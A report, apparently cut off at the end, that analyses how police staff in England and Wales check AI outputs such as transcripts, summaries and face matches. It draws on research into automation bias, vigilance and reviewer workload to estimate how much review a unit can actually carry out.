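# Human Review of Police AI in Firearms Licensing, Intelligence and Forensics: Designing Checks That People Can Carry Out

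## Police AI outputs and the people who check them

Police forces in England and Wales use, or are trying out, artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe interviews, summarise case files, search video, compare faces and footwear, and estimate who is likely to commit a crime or become the victim of one. An AI output is anything such a tool produces for police staff, such as a transcript, summary, score, risk flag or proposed match. Forces generally say that a person checks the output first. This is usually called human-in-the-loop, an arrangement in which a person must consider an AI output before anyone acts on it. That person, the reviewer, can accept, correct or reject the output.

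An officer counts as a "human in the loop" whether they spend an hour comparing a draft statement with the interview recording or click "approve" after ten seconds. *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with police, prosecutors, barristers, officials and technology firms about how the tools work in practice. Northumbria University, which published the research, reports the finding that the human in the loop often exists "in name only" and gives false assurance.

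### The tools

Until recently there was no public list of these tools. PROBabLE Futures, the four-year project behind the interviews, set out to compile one, and its latest map, from June 2026, includes 70 tools. By Northumbria's count, 27 are live and around 34 are at trial or pilot stage, and commercial vendors supply just over half of the total. Statewatch's *England and Wales*, an article on the same map, lists 27 in use, 27 tested in trials, and more than a dozen in experiments or at an unknown stage. The difference between the two counts probably comes from where one draws the line between a pilot and an experiment.

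*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) sorts the tools by their inputs and outputs, regardless of the type of algorithm. It is an interim report from December 2025, when the list had 58 tools. A tool can do more than one kind of work, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of work | What the tool does | Examples | December 2025 (58 tools) | June 2026 (70 tools) |
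|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Classifies, matches, groups or transcribes content | Recognising a face or voice; finding a weapon in an image; turning audio into text | 64% | 59% (41 tools) |
| Synthesis | Combines data to predict or profile | Probability of reoffending; crime hot spots | 33% | 27% (19 tools) |
| Generation | Produces new content from instructions | Summarising a statement; suggesting interview questions | 26% | 40% (28 tools) |

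Generation accounts for nearly all the change. The interim percentages convert to about 37, 19 and 15 tools, so synthesis stayed level while generation almost doubled. Generation gained 13 tools while the whole list grew by only 12, so some of the increase may come from the researchers learning more about tools already on their list. The map also has gaps. For the interim report, the team had spoken to officers in only seven forces, and a tool that a few officers are testing counts the same as one that a whole force uses daily. PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, has promised a public register, with a first version due in autumn 2026, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026).

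The three kinds of work require quite different checks from a reviewer. An analysis can usually be checked against one source, such as the audio recording or the pair of face images. A generated summary has to be checked against everything that went into it, because it may have left something out. A synthesised risk score is harder still to check. The reviewer can confirm that the data about the person are right, but the score is a prediction, so there is no original to compare it with.

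Forces also run tools in sequence. If one tool transcribes an interview and a second summarises the transcript, a misheard name passes into the summary. A reviewer who then compares the summary with the transcript will miss the error because both contain it.

### Licensing, intelligence and forensics

In firearms licensing, the reviewer is an officer or manager deciding whether someone may have, or keep, a gun. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists summarising documents and filling in forms among the high-potential uses of AI. It does not list licensing, but licensing involves plenty of both tasks. The AI output might be a summary of an applicant's police and medical history, or a flag on an existing holder. England and Wales have nearly 500,000 certificate holders, according to V2 Radio's *Problems with the gun licensing system are putting people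 in danger* (2026). The queue of cases puts reviewers under time pressure. Some forces consistently meet their targets and others do not, according to police chiefs' figures in *NPCC figures expose widespread firearms licensing failures*, a statement from BASC, a shooting organisation. The policing inspectorate found that at least 39 people were murdered with legally held firearms in the ten years to March 2025, or about four a year, according to Police Professional's *Firearms licensing system ‘not fit for purpose’, inspectorate says* (2026). Because serious harm is this rare, a unit could pass faulty summaries for years and not find out until someone is killed. A safe applicant who is wrongly refused loses a sport or a livelihood, and the unit may learn of the mistake only on appeal.

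Intelligence staff use information that police receive or collect to start or support investigations. Their outputs increasingly come from large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists likely tasks, including summarising reports, charts and video, and searching for a described person or object. Staff handle huge quantities of data on short deadlines. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed twelve investigators at one UK agency. Their notes record one participant describing the incoming data as "enormous" and "unlimited", and another complaining that tools produce "a lot of false positives". Intelligence staff may never learn whether an assessment was right, because if police act on a warning and nothing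 happens, they may have prevented the harm or there may have been no threat. A missed item can leave a threat in place, and a false one can lead police to use their powers against people who have done nothing. West Midlands Police included an erroneous result from Microsoft Copilot in its case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match in 2025.

Forensic reviewers are specialists who examine phones, recordings, images and physical traces. They check a match proposed by a tool, or the tool's sorting of a collection too big for anyone to go through. They often have more time than an intelligence desk, though backlogs reduce it. Of the three groups of reviewers, they have the best chance of finding out the truth, because a laboratory can test its methods on material with known answers and the defence can challenge the result in court. However, a guilty plea can end the case before anyone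 makes that challenge. A false match may help to convict an innocent person, while a guilty person may go free if a file is missed.

The volume of forensic material limits what a reviewer can check. Police Professional describes a kidnapping case in which a trial tool processed 800 hours of footage in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. A reviewer can watch the clips that such a tool returns, but the rest goes unwatched because the force uses the tool to avoid watching everything. Calder and colleagues fairly point out that where a manual search would take weeks, finding some of the relevant frames may be better than finding none. Northumbria University reports that participants at a PROBabLE Futures discussion agreed that AI tools work best for triage, which means sorting material so that some of it gets a fuller look, and should leave the final judgement to people. That seems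 right, but the sorting also determines what people see, and a reviewer can't judge clips that the tool doesn't return.

### The check, step by step

Whatever the setting, a proper check is a sequence of six steps.

1. Receive the output and recognise it for what it is. A paragraph pasted into a report with no label may never get a check at all.
2. Find the sources: the recording, the original record, the image before anyone enhanced it.
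3. Compare, in both directions. Is everything in the output also in the source, and has anything important in the source gone missing?
4. Judge whether a difference matters for the decision at hand.
5. Record what the check covered, what it found and what changed.
6. Pass the output on, or stop it.

Reviewers spend most of their time finding and comparing the sources, which leaves almost no trace. A computer system can easily log when they open and approve a document, but those actions take only seconds.

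Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a tool called ADA, which used LLMs to draft witness statements from interviews. Calder and colleagues, citing the trial's evaluation, report that one draft contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman in the interview.

Someone caught that error. Suppose instead that the draft had gone to an officer with a dozen others to clear before the end of her shift. She reads it through, finds the account coherent and sees nothing odd about a physical description in a witness statement, so she ticks the box marked "reviewed". The force's records now show that a human checked the draft, but she has not compared it with anything. Reading it more carefully would not have helped, because the false sentence looks exactly like a true one. If she had done the interview herself, she might have remembered what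 was said. Calder and colleagues note that spotting additions and omissions in statements relies partly on the memory of the people who were in the room, and a supervisor who was not there has no such memory to draw on.

The invented description is a material error, meaning one that could change a decision about a person or a case. It might send police after the wrong woman or make a weak case look stronger than it is. It could also cause a good case to fail if the defence showed that the witness never said it. Calder and colleagues warn that the error can do damage even after it is corrected, because the police should list the earlier draft among the unused material, where the defence can use it to suggest that the witness changed her story. A misspelt street name is usually not material, though it would be on a search warrant.

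The share of material errors that a reviewer finds is the detection rate:

detection rate = material errors found ÷ material errors present

Suppose a tool writes 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain one material error each, and reviewers find 40 of the errors. The detection rate is 80% and ten errors get through. The vendor then improves the tool so that only ten summaries in 1,000 contain an error. The reviewers now rarely see a mistake, so they check less carefully and find only two. The tool makes one-fifth as many errors, but the number that get through falls only from ten to eight. The PROBabLE Futures researchers warn that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfection. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to stop looking because it raised no alarm) is one reason to take this risk seriously.

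The force in this example would have trouble noticing the problem, because a drop from forty logged corrections to two looks like good news. The log counts only the errors that people corrected, so the force needs another way to find out how many errors there were.

### Four conditions

Achievable scrutiny is a check that the staff in post, with the time and information they have, can do well enough to find errors that matter. It requires time, information, competence and authority. In *AI in policing*, the legal reform charity JUSTICE similarly says that human oversight must be "real, informed and supported". The four conditions are more specific, and a manager can go through them one at a time.

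Reviewers need enough time to make the comparison, which takes longer than reading the output. Forces buy these tools to save hours, and the Home Office talks of officers finding key information in "minutes rather than days". The investigators whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed also wanted less manual work, but they wanted users to validate what the tool produced. Both wishes are reasonable, but validation uses up some of the time the tool saves. Anyone who writes a business case that counts the hours saved on drafting but not the hours spent on checking is in effect assuming that the check will not happen.

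Information means that the reviewer can get at the sources and understand them. In the Hertfordshire example, the source is the interview recording, ideally opened at the right minute. Access alone may not be enough. *Human(s) in the loop(s)* (Brandner and Louban, 2024), which draws on interviews with German police, describes evidence in languages that the investigators do not speak, full of slang and coded terms that a translation tool may get wrong. An investigator who sees the original message beside the machine translation still cannot check the translation, and has to bring in a translator.

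Competent reviewers are hard to find because checking an AI output requires knowledge of both the system and the case, which different people tend to have. Brandner and Louban found that investigators often know too little about how a system works to judge its output, while data analysts may not know enough about the case to tell which mistakes matter. They suggest creating posts that combine both kinds of expertise. A force that can't afford this will probably have to split the check between two people and allow time for them to discuss it. In the German interviews, these discussions were lengthy.

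Reviewers have authority when they can reject an output and have that decision stand. A junior member of staff whose rejection is overturned by a supervisor to clear the queue will reject fewer outputs next time. Brandner and Louban found that responsibility for digital tools in German policing was often unclear, both for individuals and for the organisation, and that the way police dealt with errors needed improvement. In England and Wales, the Home Office lets each chief officer decide when and how their force uses AI, so chief officers must delegate the power to stop an output to the staff who review it. The law also sets tests for how real a person's involvement must be.

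Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. An expert examiner with four minutes per case still has too little time, and a patient reviewer without the recording can only guess. Reviewers cannot provide most of these conditions themselves, because managers set the staffing, buy the software and decide who may overrule whom.

Police inspectors have looked at licensing in this way before, with no AI involved. In August 2021 Jake Davison killed five people in Plymouth, five weeks after police returned the shotgun and certificate they had taken from him over an assault (Sky News, *Problems with the gun licensing system are putting people in danger*, 2026). The inspectorate later reviewed the progress of Devon and Cornwall Police, examining the licensing unit's leadership and governance, the policies and processes behind its decisions, its resourcing, and its staff training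 (HMICFRS, *Firearms licensing*).

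## How attention and workload affect the detection of errors

An officer who has the time, the recording, the training and the authority to reject a draft statement can still miss a sentence that the witness never said. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch instruments, search images or take advice from automatic systems. Participants were usually willing and knew what to look for. They missed things because they had been looking for a long time, because there was rarely anything to find, or because a machine had already given an answer.

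### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943 and built a laboratory version of the job. The observer watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred.

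When observers watched for rare events in an easy task, their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half-hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement. Observers who took a 30-minute break after their first half-hour recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. In one version of his experiment, observers waited for a telephone call while they watched, and after an hour someone rang to encourage them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their detection of signals, but detection rose sharply after it came. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned the observers to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. Shalev describes the call as a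 motivating message. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, treats it as an interruption and concludes that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The telephone experiment can't separate the effect of the ringing from that of the encouragement, but the danger-zone result favours Klein and Feltmate's interpretation. So does a later experiment they describe, in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection.

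Later researchers asked what a falling detection rate means. A reviewer may have become worse at telling a faulty passage from a sound one, or she may simply want more evidence before she raises a query. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these possibilities. It measures the ability to tell the two kinds of passage apart, called sensitivity, as

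d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty passages that a reviewer queries, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound passages she queries. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). Suppose she starts the morning by querying 84% of faulty passages and 16% of sound ones. Her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. By noon she queries 50% of faulty passages and about 2% of sound ones, so her d′ is still 0 − (−2) = 2. She can tell faulty passages from sound ones as well as before, but she has become more reluctant to query them, and her detection rate has fallen from 84% to 50%. Her supervisor may think she has improved because she now raises fewer unnecessary queries.

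Researchers still disagree about how much of the decrement is reluctance. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell as well, with a substantial average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues objected that people in modern vigilance tasks raise almost no false alarms. If the false-alarm rate can't fall any further, growing reluctance lowers only the hit rate, and calculated sensitivity falls even when real sensitivity hasn't. They asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words that included tempting wrong answers, such as creatures without four legs. When they compared only the real targets with the tempting ones, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the reluctance remained. Other recent analyses point to lapses, when the person is not attending at all. Klein and Feltmate think that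 several causes operate at once, which seems the safest conclusion.

Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in 1971, expected no decline in detection when the signal stays in view. A transcript stays on the screen until someone closes it, unlike a skipped step, which is gone in a second. The vigilance decrement therefore applies directly to an operator who watches a live video feed, and less to an officer who checks documents. The officer can reread a paragraph, but may not see a reason to during a long afternoon of checking.

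### Rare errors

Mackworth's skips were rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short searches. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as an airport screener looks for a knife in a bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

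At these miss rates, people checking 1,000 pictures would miss 35 of 500 tools when tools were most common and 3 of 10 when they were rarest. If they had missed rare tools at the same rate as common ones, they would have missed fewer than one of the 10. So when an AI system makes fewer errors, fewer will probably get past reviewers, but the improvement is smaller than the system's own accuracy suggests. Detection fell less in this experiment than in the previous section's invented example of 1,000 summaries, where it dropped from 80% to 20%.

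Later work narrowed the finding but did not overturn it. Fleck and Mitroff showed in 2007 that some misses occurred because people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no", and they often corrected their answers when allowed to. With harder pictures, many misses remained even when people could change their answers. Wolfe and colleagues later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners too, so it is not limited to students in a laboratory.

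A 1969 experiment described by Klein and Feltmate suggests a cause. Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Where larger disks were common, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms, which means they had become more willing to say yes. Klein and Feltmate also cite an analysis of 30 studies in which people seemed to overestimate at first how often a target would appear, then report less as they learned the true rate. A licensing officer who finds nothing wrong in her first 200 summaries has learned that the tool's errors are rare, and she will probably raise fewer queries as a result.

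### Following the machine

In those experiments, people looked at the pointer or the picture for themselves. A reviewer of an AI output usually starts with the AI's answer, which can lead to automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of this bias, with 19,774 participants in total. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not alert them.

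Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in 1999. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with several gauges to watch. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew this. Half the students also had a computerised aid that pointed out events on the gauges and was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the aid.

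A police error of commission helped to keep Angela Lipps in jail for more than five months. Officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 after facial recognition software picked her out as a likely match in a North Dakota bank fraud case. She had never been to North Dakota and could prove where she was at the time. Vagle (2026) notes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that the software's manufacturer requires trained staff to corroborate matches independently, and that it is unclear how much corroboration took place. We therefore can't tell from this case whether someone checked the match badly or hardly checked it.

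Suppose a tool searches a suspect's phone and flags 40 of its 20,000 messages. A detective reads all 40 carefully but never opens the one containing a threat to kill, which the tool missed because the sender used slang. This is an error of omission. Nobody is wrongly arrested, so nobody complains, which is probably one reason the police failures reported in newspapers are so often errors of commission. Omissions may also be harder to catch. Romeo and Conti cite a 2024 experiment by Matzen and colleagues in which people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than noticing false alarms.

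In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx call the bias weak when people follow a system without looking at contrary evidence they could easily consult, and strong when they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. An officer who never opens the recording has the weak form. Putting the recording one click away might correct this, but it would do little for a colleague who has heard the recording and still assumes the software must have picked up something he missed.

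### Workload, time and reliable tools

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that people stop checking a machine's work because, when they have several jobs to do, they move their attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling. This is called complacency, though it need not involve laziness. In the experiments behind their account, people who only had to monitor an automated system noticed most of its failures, while people who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many more, especially when the system had failed at a steady, low rate. Parasuraman and Manzey saw complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention, but Romeo and Conti note that other researchers still treat them as separate.

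Police reviewers rarely have only one job. The licensing officer who checks a summary also answers the phone, and in Mackworth's experiment merely expecting a call lowered detection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem among people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. The same person has to pursue her own goal, judge whether each step is safe and keep granting permission to continue. The result is "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, many of them about software developers, but people who process many near-identical forms are likely to recognise the problem.

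Reducing officers' workload would not prevent all automation bias. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people doing a single task as well. The difficulty of verifying the machine's output mattered more than the number of tasks. If an officer has to search three databases to confirm one line of a summary, she is likely to trust the line even if she has no other work.

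Time pressure makes an AI's suggestion more persuasive, and the effect depends on whether the pressure comes before or after people see the suggestion. In a 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues, people looked at a problem alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, then decided. Those with less time to decide after seeing the suggestion moved closer to it, while those with more time to look beforehand trusted their own judgement more. The effect was weaker in tasks that needed spatial reasoning. If a force cuts a review from ten minutes to four, reviewers will therefore be less thorough and will also lean further towards the tool's output.

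Lyell and Coiera found that greater accuracy can increase automation bias, because it gives people good reason to trust the system. This is understandable from the reviewer's position. If one output in 100 contains a material error and each check takes five minutes, a reviewer who misses nothing will still average more than eight hours of checking per error found. Other work waits while she checks, and each output without an error makes the next check seem less worthwhile.

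Managers tend to respond to missed errors by reminding staff to take care. The evidence that reminders work is mostly poor. Mackworth's danger-zone warning had no effect. In a 2023 study described by Romeo and Conti, Kupfer and colleagues told people who were using AI to select job candidates that they were responsible for the decision, and this did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked. Telling them about the errors the AI might make did lead them to check more. However, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. A reviewer has no spare attention to give in response to a general reminder at the top of a screen. If she knows that the tool often confuses two people with the same surname, she can focus on that error, and expecting to explain her decision to someone gives her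 a reason to do so.

### Which errors people catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on these questions outside policing, in which 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had supplied these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The first three were either all right or all wrong. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

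Detection depended heavily on the kind of error. People caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules about which figures count. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, also lists the detectability of errors among the things oversight depends on. In a licensing summary, a wrong date of birth is comparable to a mistyped figure. Calling an allegation "resolved" when the complainant withdrew out of fear is comparable to an error about which figures count. All the words may match the record, and only someone who understands domestic abuse cases will see the problem. An overall detection rate of 80% could hide a very low rate for errors like that.

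Beck and colleagues also varied the effort needed to reject a suggestion. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer as wrong. The researchers present this as a cognitive shortcut that reduces engagement, but accuracy was slightly higher in the group with the extra work (68% against 66%), and there was no difference in a statistical model that allowed for other factors. These workers let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like greater reluctance to reject rather than a reduced ability to spot errors. For police, wrongly accepting a summary is the more serious error because it might lead to a death, whereas wrongly rejecting one wastes a few minutes. A form that requires a written reason for each rejection but not for an approval therefore pushes staff towards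 the more serious error.

Half the workers could win a 75p bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. This is weak evidence against incentives in general, because the bonus was small and most workers could expect not to win it. The result fits the view that many of the workers were already trying and could not see the errors.

Attitudes to AI mattered more, and Beck and colleagues call them the strongest predictor of performance. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked it accepted more wrong figures. This is not enough reason for a force to staff its review desk with sceptics, because more than half of the scored suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which favoured suspicious reviewers. The sceptics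 also rejected more correct figures. With a tool that is wrong once in 100 outputs, the same suspicion would produce many needless queries for each error found.

People spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively. Total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower workers caught more errors once the researchers adjusted for age, attitude and other differences. Logging the time spent on each review can reveal an approval made in ten seconds, but it can't show that a longer review was done well.

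### How much experience helps

Experienced people resist wrong suggestions better than beginners. The clearest figures in Romeo and Conti's review come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Bond and colleagues (2018) gave 30 doctors heart traces with automated diagnoses, half of them wrong. Fifteen of the doctors were cardiology fellows, training as specialists.

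| Reviewers | Accuracy without a wrong suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Doctors outside cardiology | 86.4% | 27.4% | 59.0 |
| Cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% | 43.2 |

The groups in each study performed about equally well when the machine was right. The experts did much better than the beginners when it was wrong, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. A manager could easily miss this difference if a new recruit and a 20-year veteran perform alike on ordinary cases.

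Among the radiologists, the less experienced were more likely to follow the AI when it set the risk category too high, but errors of omission were similar in all three groups. Knowing the subject seems to help people challenge a wrong claim more than it helps them notice a missing one. This matters for police because much of what a summary or search tool does is leave things out.

Other studies suggest that experience helps people catch AI errors mainly when it is in the task itself. Kücking and colleagues tested 210 nurses and doctors on wound assessment in 2024, and those who had trained in wound care or diagnosed better unaided were less likely to agree with false AI advice. Seniority alone offers less protection. Keding and Meissner gave AI advice to 150 senior executives choosing research investments, who came to rely on it too much because it seemed objective. Horowitz and Kahn found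 that people with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too heavily more often than those who knew very little or a great deal. A short awareness course may therefore leave officers more confident in a tool without making them better at catching its mistakes.

### From the laboratory to police work

Most of these participants were students, online workers or doctors, and none of the experiments described so far took place in a working police unit. Officers would probably detect more errors than the laboratory figures suggest, for two reasons. Participants lack background knowledge that could help them spot the planted errors, whereas an investigator may know the family and the street. The decline that Mackworth measured also depends on a long, monotonous watch, and an officer who moves between documents, calls and colleagues is often interrupted.

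Other differences suggest the opposite. Beck and colleagues gave workers the answer on the same screen as the suggestion and only ten items to check, which they acknowledge may be too few for fatigue to appear. Police reviewers may have to find the source first, and they do the job every day for years. High stakes will not necessarily keep them alert. In a 2020 experiment by Sato and colleagues, people working with a warning system that was only 70% reliable trusted it more when the risk was high, particularly under a heavy workload, although they continued to monitor it.

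In 2023, Selten and colleagues tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and Romeo and Conti count the study among those that found no evidence of automation bias. This is only partly reassuring, because an officer who accepts outputs that agree with him will catch only the errors that contradict his judgement. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a discriminatory form of this habit in decisions about teachers' contracts, where participants were more inclined to follow a low score against a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than against one with a Dutch name. In firearms licensing, the same habit could lead an officer who liked an applicant at the home visit to accept a summary that omits a reason to refuse the application.

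Police staff worry about over-reliance. In November 2025, the PROBabLE Futures project, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held a workshop at which people from policing, government, industry and universities tried out LLM tools. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports one participant's view that the tool is there to help an officer work faster, "but it's the overreliance that's the risk". The paper warns that users who are short of time, inexperienced or unskilled may rely on outputs without adequate checks, and it recommends giving experienced officers access first. The medical results support that advice for errors where the tool states something wrong, but much less for errors where it leaves something out. Ogbonna and colleagues also caution that time savings may be a sign that officers are accepting outputs uncritically. These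 are opinions from a workshop that did not measure how many errors officers find.

The experiments suggest that police reviewers will miss more errors when they are busy, when errors are rare and when the output agrees with what they already think. They don't provide a detection rate that a force can assume will apply to its own staff. The figures above range from 82% for a mistyped number to under 20% for a difficult image with a wrong suggestion attached, and the rate for a licensing summary could fall anywhere between them. A force can find out its own rate only by testing its staff on outputs with known errors.

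## Calculating how much review a unit can carry out

A unit's review capacity is the number of outputs it can check properly in a given period. Reviewers' hours limit this number, however good the reviewers are. To calculate it, a manager needs to know how many hours reviewers have for checking and how many minutes a proper check takes. The manager also needs to know how many outputs arrive, to see whether the unit can check them all.

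The figures in this example are all illustrative. A unit receives 120 AI summaries a day, six of which contain one material error each. A proper check, with the sources open, takes 20 minutes. The unit has three reviewers, and each has six hours a day for checking after meetings, calls and breaks.

- Work arriving: 120 × 20 minutes = 40 hours a day
- Time available: 3 × 6 hours = 18 hours a day
- Review capacity: 18 hours ÷ 20 minutes = 54 outputs a day
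- Utilisation (work arriving ÷ work the unit can do): 40 ÷ 18 = 222%

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can review, expresses the same limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the total time available. If V × L is greater than C, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review.

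The 20-minute average is the easiest figure to get wrong. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and ten pages to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references, each of which counts as one application. Similarly, a two-line caution and a 15-year medical history can each produce one summary. The average should come from timing staff on a realistic mixture of cases, including the time they spend finding records, correcting errors and writing down what changed.

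### Queues near full utilisation

At 222% utilisation, the unit falls behind by 66 outputs a day, or 330 in a five-day week. Even a unit with enough total hours can build up a long queue, because outputs arrive in bunches and some checks take an hour. Reviewers can't save unused time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. The closer a unit is to full utilisation, the less spare time it has to clear the queue.

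The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one reviewer, outputs that arrive at random and checks that vary widely in length. If utilisation is u, the average number of outputs waiting or under review is u/(1 − u). The average time from arrival to completion is the average length of a check divided by (1 − u).

| Utilisation | Average number waiting or under review | Average time to completion (20-minute checks) |
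|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 33 hours 20 minutes |

Raising a unit's workload from 80% to 95% of its review capacity adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the average queue almost five times as long. At 100%, the average queue grows without limit.

Real units usually have several reviewers sharing a queue, which shortens the wait, but the queue still grows sharply near full utilisation. The unit in the example would need at least seven reviewers to keep up. Seven would have 42 hours for 40 hours of work, a utilisation of 95%, and the standard formula for a shared queue gives an average queue of about 17. An eighth reviewer would cut utilisation to 83% and the average queue to under three.

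The eighth reviewer matters even more when someone is away. If one of seven reviewers takes two weeks off, the unit falls behind by 12 outputs a day and has 120 waiting when the reviewer returns. The full team has only two spare hours a day, enough for six extra checks, so catching up takes another 20 working days. A team of eight with one person away runs at 95% utilisation, and its queue lengthens but doesn't keep growing. It is therefore sensible to plan for about 85% utilisation, which in this example means 47 hours of reviewer time a day, or eight people. However, 85% is not a fixed rule, and an intelligence desk with urgent deadlines would need more slack.

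### Ways to use 18 hours

Suppose the force won't pay for five more reviewers. The manager could ask the existing three to skim all 120 summaries, at nine minutes each, or to check 54 properly and leave the rest unchecked. They could pick the 54 at random or use triage to find the riskiest. The table assumes that skimming catches 40% of errors and a proper check catches 85%, and that the riskiest 54 summaries contain 75% of the errors.

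| Approach | Outputs checked | Errors in those outputs | Errors found | Errors missed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 120 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Check 54 at random | 54 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Check the riskiest 54 | 54 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Check everything, with eight reviewers | 120 | 6 | 5.1 | 0.9 |

Triage catches the most errors of the approaches that three people can manage, but this depends on what share of errors skimming finds and how well the summaries are ranked. If skimming found 60% of errors, it would catch 3.6 a day, almost as many as triage. Above 64%, it would catch more. Skimming would also catch more if the top 54 summaries held less than 47% of the errors.

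There is some evidence that hurried review is worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This supports the direction of the assumption but not the figure of 40%. A unit can estimate its own figure with a test that *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends to organisations that use AI agents. Reviewers examine some past cases with ample time to establish the right answers, and the unit compares those answers with what people catch at their normal workload.

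Skimming appeals to managers because the force can say that a person reviewed every output. With triage, the force has to admit that nobody checked 66 of the 120 summaries. This admission is useful because the force then has to decide what staff may do with those 66. If officers use them, more than half of the unit's outputs are used without human review. If the force withholds them, officers have to work from the original records, which takes time that the tool was supposed to save.

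### Choosing what to check

A unit should rank outputs by how much harm a check is likely to prevent for each minute it takes. This depends on four things:

priority = (chance of a material error × harm if it gets through × chance that a reviewer finds it) ÷ minutes needed

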